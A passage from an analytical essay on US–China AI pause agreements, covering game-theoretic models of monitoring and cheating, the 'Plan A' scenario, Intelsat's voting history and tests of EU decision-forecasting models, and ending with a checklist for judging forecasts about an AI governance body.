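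Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other fails to respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. These numbers are illustrative choices, not estimates. Inspectors would detect a secret programme at a rate of m findings a month, so the chance that they missed it throughout a window of w months would be e^(−mw). A country that got caught would end up in the race. It complies if

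1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

which means mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

That monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by 27m. Pausing is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country would accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, which Gan calculates as 6.89 months from the unrounded figures. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would reduce each country's payoff by more than pausing would add.

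| Assumption | Last month in which both could support the pause |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

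If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would need a window of only 3.45 months. Support would then last until month 31.8, when so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart before a secret programme could catch up. Between rivals with equal computing power, the follower would need 4.4 months to catch up. That is too short for a pause to begin at the original monitoring cost, but halving the cost would make it long enough.

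At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would have only a 32% chance of detecting a secret programme in time. That would deter a government that judged the odds correctly, because cheating would be unprofitable on average, but a government that misjudged them and cheated anyway would probably succeed.

The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that being overtaken during the pause is itself a serious loss. In the main example, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpassed human experts in every field, even if it waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated. If being first to build that AI were all that mattered, the follower would have no reason to cheat. The model also simplifies the leader's temptation to cheat by giving the follower a fixed 12 months to respond. If that window shrank as computing power grew, support could end at month 12.4. Even when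 the conditions hold, a race remains possible, because each country would race if it expected the other to.

### Plan A and decisions by bargaining

Gan presents the model as a test for a scenario called Plan A. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They keep developing AI under joint monitoring, pause in 2035 when it reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

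Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and can verify what the others are doing, without a global regulator. The US and China jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, reports an estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. By the project's calculation, a country would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with the rest.

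The plan gives the countries no voting rule. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after deployment. Chinese regulators think the research is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban in both countries. More generally, countries ban a training practice when most of them consider it unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". Other countries join later as observers with little or no vote, and in return they get access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

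In the draft US–China agreement by Scher and colleagues, either country could veto a new decision. Under Plan A, each government decides for its own companies by default, so a country that wants to stop the other's research has to persuade or threaten it. A forecaster would therefore have no votes to count and would have to judge whose threats the others believed.

Each side's ultimate threat is to destroy the other's computing power, though it would lose its own. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that governments would not accept such a threat without a procedure for settling disputes before anyone carried it out. International agreements usually narrow what the parties can bargain over, but Plan A would leave nearly everything open. Agreeing on such a procedure may not be easy, according to the essay, because the US and China would each reject a tie-breaking rule that favoured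 the other, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

One of the plan's creators replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would accept a better design. The creator thought open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments settled each dispute as it arose. That may be right, but settling disputes this way would make Plan A's decisions much harder to forecast than those of a body that votes.

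The plan's creators give the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% annually, and the agreement would have a 49% chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040 without either.

### Would the US and China join?

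A common objection to any pause is that each country gains by racing, whatever the others do. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) agrees that a state that slowed down alone could fall behind its rivals, and concludes that lasting restraint requires states to verify one another's compliance. They might refuse, especially if inspectors wanted to enter military data centres. Some might also stockpile chips before a ban. Barnett thinks pressure could deal with a few states that did not comply, unless they had large numbers of untracked chips.

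Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could favour a pause if governments thought losing control of AI would be bad enough. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A simpler version illustrates the argument, using the same risk but otherwise invented numbers. Two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. Each has a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause, but a country that races while its rival pauses has a 90% chance. Each country that races adds an independent 15% risk of a catastrophe that would leave no prize and inflict a loss of C on each country.

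If the rival pauses, a country gets 0.5 by pausing and 0.765 − 0.15C by racing, so it prefers to pause if C is above about 1.8. If the rival races, it gets 0.085 − 0.15C by pausing and 0.361 − 0.2775C by racing, so it prefers to pause if C is above about 2.2.

| Cost of catastrophe, where winning is worth 1 | What each country does |
|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | Races whatever the rival does |
| 1.8 to 2.2 | Pauses only if it expects the rival to pause |
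| Above 2.2 | Pauses whatever the rival does |

Verification matters most in the middle row, where both countries want to pause but neither wants to pause alone. Roussel and colleagues add a case with unequal countries, in which the leading country pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

They think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because more people regard uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Public opinion is indirect evidence of what a government would sign, and the danger is disputed. Semafor reports that some supporters of faster AI development have criticised Plan A because they reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. A president who agreed with these critics would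 put C well below 1.8.

China's interest in an agreement is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten argues that China is behind the US, so agreeing to advance at the same rate would be better for it than losing the race. The critical essay replies that China may not expect to lose, because the US lead in AI models is perhaps eight months and China leads in many other industries, including batteries and robots. Friedman argues that China might prefer to keep control of its own AI, and that better verification cannot create an agreement that the two governments do not want.

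Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes AI as a means rather than an end for China, whose leading developers think less about AGI. This could make a pause at the frontier easier for China to accept, provided it could keep using existing models. It could also make China less willing to allow foreign inspectors into its data centres, because it would see less need to guard against losing a race to AGI.

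A creator of the plan, replying to the essay, said the US would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. But in Gan's model, rivals have less time to respond to cheating as they become more alike, so the US might become willing to sign just as the agreement became harder to sustain.

Greater fear of catastrophe can also weaken an agreement. In Gan's main example, each country expects the other to restart its programme if it detects cheating. When Gan raises the chance that a race would end in catastrophe to 80%, the leader would at first rather fall behind than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower from cheating. Safety research during the pause would eventually make a race safe enough for the threat to be believable, but both countries could support the pause only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At a 28% risk, the threat would be believable from the start,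 but the pause would bring so little benefit that support would end almost immediately.

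## Checking the forecast against comparable bodies

A forecast about an AI body starts from a charter and estimates of what governments want. Forecasts of this kind can be checked against the records of older international bodies. In those bodies, counting votes has usually identified the members that could block a decision, but it has been much worse at predicting what the members would decide.

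### The votes in the original Intelsat

The United States and its allies founded the original Intelsat in August 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. The US was far enough ahead to build the system alone. Forethought explains that the US chose a joint project largely to score a victory over the Soviet Union and win influence in developing countries.

Each member had votes in proportion to its investment, which the founders set from estimates of international telephone traffic. The treaty text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the US 61.0% of the votes. (Forethought's history gives 60.1%, which seems to be an error.) Fifteen European members had 30.5% between them, and Canada, Australia and Japan had the other 8.5%.

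The governing committee had to try for unanimity. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters, and the US could supply that majority alone. But 14 kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and the prices charged to users, needed 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. With the US at 61 votes, they needed 73.5. The US could not pass these decisions alone, but it could block them because the other members had only 39 votes in total.

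The blocs explain the figure of 12.5. The European governments had negotiated together, and the US had insisted on bringing in Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight. Those three could give the US only 8.5 of the 12.5 extra votes it needed. Britain, France or Germany alone could have supplied the other four, but if all the Europeans refused, the decision failed.

After 60 days, however, some of these decisions needed only 8.5 extra votes, exactly the combined total of Canada, Australia and Japan. Europe could then delay such a decision but could stop it only if one of those three also refused. The lower figure applied only to the satellites, budgets, contracts and launches of the initial system. Europe's veto over prices, and over standards for the ground stations that members would build, had no time limit.

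If we assume that Europe always voted as one bloc, and Canada, Australia and Japan as another, we can use the Shapley–Shubik index to measure how much voting power Europe lost because of the 60-day rule.

| Votes needed beyond those of the US | US | Europe | Canada, Australia and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 8.5, after 60 days | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

In the second row, the blocs have the same power as A, B and C had with 50, 49 and 1 votes.

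New members could weaken Europe further. Together they could receive up to 17% of the votes, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion, but the 12.5-vote requirement stayed fixed. Once newcomers held about 4.4%, they and Canada, Australia and Japan would together have had 12.5 votes. If all of them sided with the US, Europe could no longer have blocked a decision. Before then, Europe could have used its veto against newcomers, because approving a newcomer's share was one of the 14 decisions. But the founders had declared that all states should have access to the system, so keeping newcomers out would have been awkward.

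### Where the rules restrained the US

Forethought reports that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. This may be because the US softened its proposals to win European votes, or because the Europeans expected to lose on day 61 and so agreed. To tell which, one would need to know what the US wanted before each negotiation began.

Intelsat's biggest early question was which kind of satellite to use, and the US got its way. It wanted satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, partly because they suited cheaper ground stations in developing countries. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, held the American votes and also managed the system. Abbott Washburn, a US negotiator, recalled in an interview kept by COMSAT History that for six years Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States".

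Some western European governments hoped Intelsat's contracts would support their own space industries, while many other members mainly wanted good, cheap equipment. The agreement required the committee to buy the best equipment at the best price. The committee had to spread the work among members, roughly in proportion to their shares, only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. A fully proportional split would have given British firms about $17 million of the originally estimated $200 million cost.

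European firms could probably seldom match an American bid for a whole satellite. France and Germany launched Europe's first communications satellite in 1974, nine years after Intelsat's first, on an American rocket. Contracts above $500,000 needed the committee's approval, and under the voting rules a united Europe could delay an award to an American firm for 60 days but could not award the contract to a European one. Comsat had also ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed, and the agreement left existing contracts in force.

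### How the US lost its majority

In 1964, Europe also secured a promise to renegotiate. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and a conference would follow. Both sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position. But the interim agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it, which favoured the US.

*INTELSAT Conference Issues* (1968), briefing papers by the US officials Doyle and Miller, records that the US had proposed a two-thirds majority for important decisions. The US expected to keep more than a third of the votes for some years, so this rule would have preserved its veto. The European governments replied that one, two or three of the largest members should not be able to impose or prevent a decision. Doyle and Miller concluded that the US could not obtain a permanent veto and considered what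 to ask for in exchange, such as a guarantee that Comsat would remain manager for a fixed period.

They were not very worried about losing the veto. They would rather accept a rule that one or two members could not block a decision than a cut in the American share, because the US "almost certainly could always find two or more other members" to side with it. A forecaster who measured American influence by the veto would have overestimated what the US was giving up.

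The conference also changed whose votes counted. Doyle and Miller recommended one vote for each of the 63 member governments, because the other governments would have seen a request for weighted voting as proof that the US meant to dominate. They suggested requiring two-thirds of the delegations, or 42, to approve the final text. The US had more than half the votes in the committee but would have had only one of 63 at the conference. It could still have refused to join the new organisation, and its government controlled the only rockets its allies could use to launch the satellites.

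Europe had begun to look for an alternative. The first study of a joint European communications satellite system dates to the end of 1966, according to a history published by ESA, the European Space Agency. The alternative was still weak, because a 1965 presidential directive barred US launches of rival communications satellites, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979.

Talks began in February 1969, with a target of January 1970. Japan and Australia, which had started with less than 5% of the votes between them, proposed the compromise on which a working group based its draft. The members agreed the text in May 1971, and it took effect on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

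The permanent agreement capped the US vote at 40%, however much it used the system. Comsat lost its role as manager, though it stayed on until 1979. A substantive decision now needed at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever votes they held. The US therefore needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the US had opposed.

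The interim rules formally required the US to accommodate Europe, but the US dominated the choices that mattered most to it. It later lost its majority, and Comsat lost its role. Nobody could have predicted these losses from the committee's voting rules, because they let the US block every change. Forethought suggests that the US might accept a similar exchange for AGI, with strong control at first and less later. It would have less reason to do so if its lead were growing.

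### Bodies that seldom vote

Formal votes are rare on the executive boards of the IMF and the World Bank, as Forethought notes in its review of voting structures. When a board votes, a director who represents several small countries casts all their votes together, and at the World Bank the director cannot split them. A country's votes can therefore count for the side it opposed. Forethought quotes a 1980 survey which found that organisations with weighted voting also had the most consensus. The survey attributed this partly to their narrow functions and to objective criteria for their decisions. An AI body could have objective criteria for the size of a training run, but its functions would hardly be narrow.

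The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank provides better evidence about joining than about voting. Votes in this China-led bank depend on contributions, and Britain joined with about 3% of the votes and the Netherlands with about 1%. US allies are evidently willing to accept a very small say in some bodies led by another power. Forethought wonders whether they would do so in bodies that are not lending institutions, or that do not require large contributions. A joint AI project would probably require large contributions but would not be a lending institution.

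The EU holds about 45% of the votes at ITER, the fusion project, but the members must agree unanimously on the budget, new members, amendments, the rules of procedure and the system of weighted votes. If a simple majority of weighted votes decided these matters, the EU would have a Shapley–Shubik index of 71% and each of the other six members 5%. Under unanimity, each of the seven has 14%. An analyst who looked up only the vote shares and assumed a simple majority would overstate the EU's power over the budget by a factor of five.

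The EU's Council of Ministers can pass most laws by a qualified majority, which is now at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Tax and security measures still need unanimity. Researchers who counted the Council's published votes from the 1990s found no recorded opposition to roughly three-quarters or more of its decisions. Ministers often kept negotiating after they had enough votes to win.

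### Does the count still matter when nobody votes?

EU budget data support Blake and Payton's view that members bargain with the likely vote in mind even when nobody votes. In *Evidence with insight*, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén cite two studies of what each member state receives from the budget. In the first, voting power, as measured by the Shapley–Shubik index, explained these receipts far better than a country's income or the size of its farm sector. The second, which covered 1976 to 2001, confirmed the result and found that the index explained receipts even better when certain states were treated as standing blocs.

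*Power in the European Union* (Golub 2020) reviews studies that measured how close each law came to what each government had wanted. On this measure, however, governments with more votes did no better than the others, and in some studies they did worse. Finland did better than France, Germany and Italy, and Denmark did better than France.

The two findings would be consistent if large states made concessions on laws in return for money. Golub tested a version of this idea in earlier work by adjusting each state's power for its net receipts from the budget, but the adjustment did not improve predictions of the laws. Voting power may matter more when members divide something up than when they set a rule. If so, a power index would be more useful for forecasting how an AI body shares out chips or profits than for forecasting how strict it makes a testing standard.

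Schneider and colleagues think that many EU officials regard consensus as the right way to decide. Governments also need each other's support on later issues. Their alliances change so much from issue to issue that a single scale, such as left to right, accounts for only a third of the variation in their positions. A government that gives way to an outvoted neighbour today can expect the same treatment when it is outvoted itself.

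### The largest test of forecasting models

Robert Thomson and colleagues compared several forecasting models in *The European Union Decides* (2006). They chose 66 proposals for EU laws, containing 162 disputed issues, from when the EU had 15 members. They used interviews with people close to the negotiations to place the options for each issue on a scale from 0 to 100. They also recorded which option each government, the European Commission and the European Parliament preferred, how much each cared about the issue, and what the EU decided.

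*Evaluating political decision-making models* (Achen 2009) compares the forecasts with the decisions. It opens with a warning example, the economist Irving Fisher's claim in October 1929 that share prices had reached a permanently high plateau.

The most accurate was the compromise model, which takes a weighted average of what everyone wants:

predicted outcome = (x₁p₁s₁ + … + xₙpₙsₙ) ÷ (p₁s₁ + … + pₙsₙ)

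Here xᵢ is the position member i prefers, pᵢ is its power, and sᵢ is its salience, meaning how much it cares about the issue. The researchers generally measured power with the Shapley–Shubik index.

Suppose the founders of Intelsat for AGI must decide how much testing an AI model needs, from 0 for none to 100 for the most anyone has proposed. The US prefers 20 and the other eight prefer 80. With a power index of 4/9 for the US and 5/72 for each of the others, and equal salience, the forecasting model predicts 53. If the eight cared half as much as the US, it would predict 43. A plain average of the nine positions, which ignores power and salience, is 73.

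| Model | What decides the outcome | Result in the EU test |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Everyone's position, weighted by power and salience | Most accurate of the models, with typical errors of 17 to 27 points |
| Exchange | Pairs of members trading support on different issues | No improvement on the compromise model |
| Challenge | Members putting pressure on one another, with threats in the background | Slightly better than the procedural models |
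| Procedural | The voting rule and the order in which members act | Least accurate |

An error of 17 to 27 points is large. Always guessing 50 would miss by 25 on average if outcomes were spread evenly over the scale. Golub also points out that a plain average of the members' positions was as accurate as the compromise model, so adding each government's voting power to its position did not measurably improve the forecast.

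Golub then used a computer search to find the power scores that best fitted the 162 outcomes. Some governments had much more or less power than their votes implied, and their power varied greatly with the legislative procedure. With 17 scores to adjust, a good fit to past decisions is easy to achieve and does not show that the same scores would predict new ones. Golub acknowledges that the compromise model or the data may be at fault. The University of Konstanz now recommends a third version of the dataset, published in 2022, which researchers could use for a new test.

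### Why simple averages did well

The obvious explanation is the habit of consensus, since negotiators who try to satisfy everyone will tend to reach a result between their positions. Averages also have a statistical advantage, because a guess near the middle of a scale can't miss by much more than half the scale. A procedural model often picks a point near one end, so it can miss by almost the whole scale.

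Errors in the data could hurt the more elaborate models most, since these depend on details such as which government's position is closest to the existing policy. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014), in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, examined this objection and concluded that the bargaining models' advantage was robust to such errors. Junge and König (2007) describe earlier tests in which the forecast hardly changed when researchers modelled the procedure differently, but changed more when they described governments' preferences on two dimensions rather than one. A forecaster with limited time should probably spend more of it on what members want than on the procedure.

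Procedural models have done better where failing to agree would have been damaging. In *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms*, Franchino and Mariotto (2022) studied reforms made between 1997 and 2013. The compromise model was again accurate, but so was a procedural model that accounted for the consequences of failing to agree. Franchino and Mariotto suggest that earlier procedural models may have performed poorly because researchers had misjudged those consequences. This is especially relevant to an AI treaty, because failing to agree could leave rivals racing each other.

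All these tests have a limitation for predicting coalitions. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson observed in *Bargaining in the European Union* that researchers had checked only the final outcomes, although the models also imply which governments will shift position during bargaining. A model could predict the right outcome and still be wrong about who agreed with whom.

### Bueno de Mesquita's record

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who developed the challenge model, has long claimed that about 90% of his forecasts are correct, and cites an evaluation by the CIA. In a small test on EU decisions that he published with Frans Stokman in 1994, his model did as well as the compromise and exchange models or slightly better, though the differences could have been due to chance. In the larger test, both models did clearly better than his. Schneider and colleagues attribute the earlier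 result to luck.

In *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* (2004), Bueno de Mesquita praised the comparison's rigour and called such contests "exceptionally rare" in political science. He also questioned whether the data suited every theory equally well and whether all the models treated an issue as part of a continuing relationship.

The 90% figure is hard to compare with an error of 20 points, because it counts each forecast as either right or wrong. How impressive it is depends on how difficult the questions were. In a council that passes 85% of proposals, someone who always predicts that a proposal will pass will be right 85% of the time.

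Schneider and colleagues also suggest why the challenge model might do better outside the EU. They think EU governments seldom threaten one another because regular threats would destroy the habit of consensus. Under Plan A, the US and China would settle disputes largely through threats, so the challenge model might predict the outcomes better than an average would. Nobody has a comparable set of 162 decisions to test this on.

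### What makes AI different

The EU tests had 17 participants, while a frontier AI agreement might depend on two. Suppose the US wants 0 on some scale, China wants 100, and both care equally. The compromise model predicts 50, but if the two fail to agree and the default is 100, the prediction is off by 50 points. The two countries might also oppose each other on issue after issue. A government that gave way could not then count on its rival to give way later, and the habit of consensus might never form.

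Intelsat involved private companies. Each government could name a public or private body to hold its shares and cast its votes, and the US named Comsat. The President appointed only three of Comsat's 15 directors, but officials expected to be able to tell the company how to vote, and the government controlled the rockets. In frontier AI, by contrast, companies own the models and most of the chips. A government could win a vote on a training limit and then spend a year in court or in its legislature trying to make a developer obey. Companies could also lobby their government before the vote, and a table of members' votes would not show this lobbying.

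Intelsat's renegotiation took four years from the first conference to the day the new agreement took effect. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of 81 over four years, and members could end up bargaining over a limit that no longer restrained anyone. Even during Intelsat's 60-day delay, the computation needed would fall by about 17%. Fast progress also gives members less time to build the trust and the record of past favours that consensus seems to need.

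### A checklist for judging a forecast

A reader can ask these questions of any forecast about an AI body:

1. **What would show that it was wrong?** "The US will dominate the board" can hardly fail. "There is a 70% chance that the board will raise the limit on training runs before 2031" can be scored, at least as one of a series.
2. **Does it beat an easy guess?** Compare it with the plain average of the members' positions, and with the guess that nothing will change.
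3. **Does it use the rule for this particular decision?** At ITER, the vote shares give the wrong answer for the budget.
4. **Where did the members' positions come from?** Look for evidence from before the decision. People interviewed afterwards may describe the outcome as what they wanted all along.
5. **How easily does the result change?** Move one important member by 20 points, or halve how much it cares, and calculate again.
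6. **What would each member lose if the talks failed?** If the forecaster has left this out, the forecast probably exaggerates how readily members will refuse.
7. **Does it name the coalition or only the outcome?** A good record on outcomes says little about who will vote together.
8. **Will the same votes and rules apply on the day?** New members could have ended Europe's veto in Intelsat, and a conference with different rules ended the American majority.
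9. **Who has to carry out the decision?** If the answer is a private developer, the forecast needs a separate estimate of whether its government can make it comply.
10. **Where are the forecaster's mistakes?** A published list of every forecast, including the failures, is worth more than a success rate.
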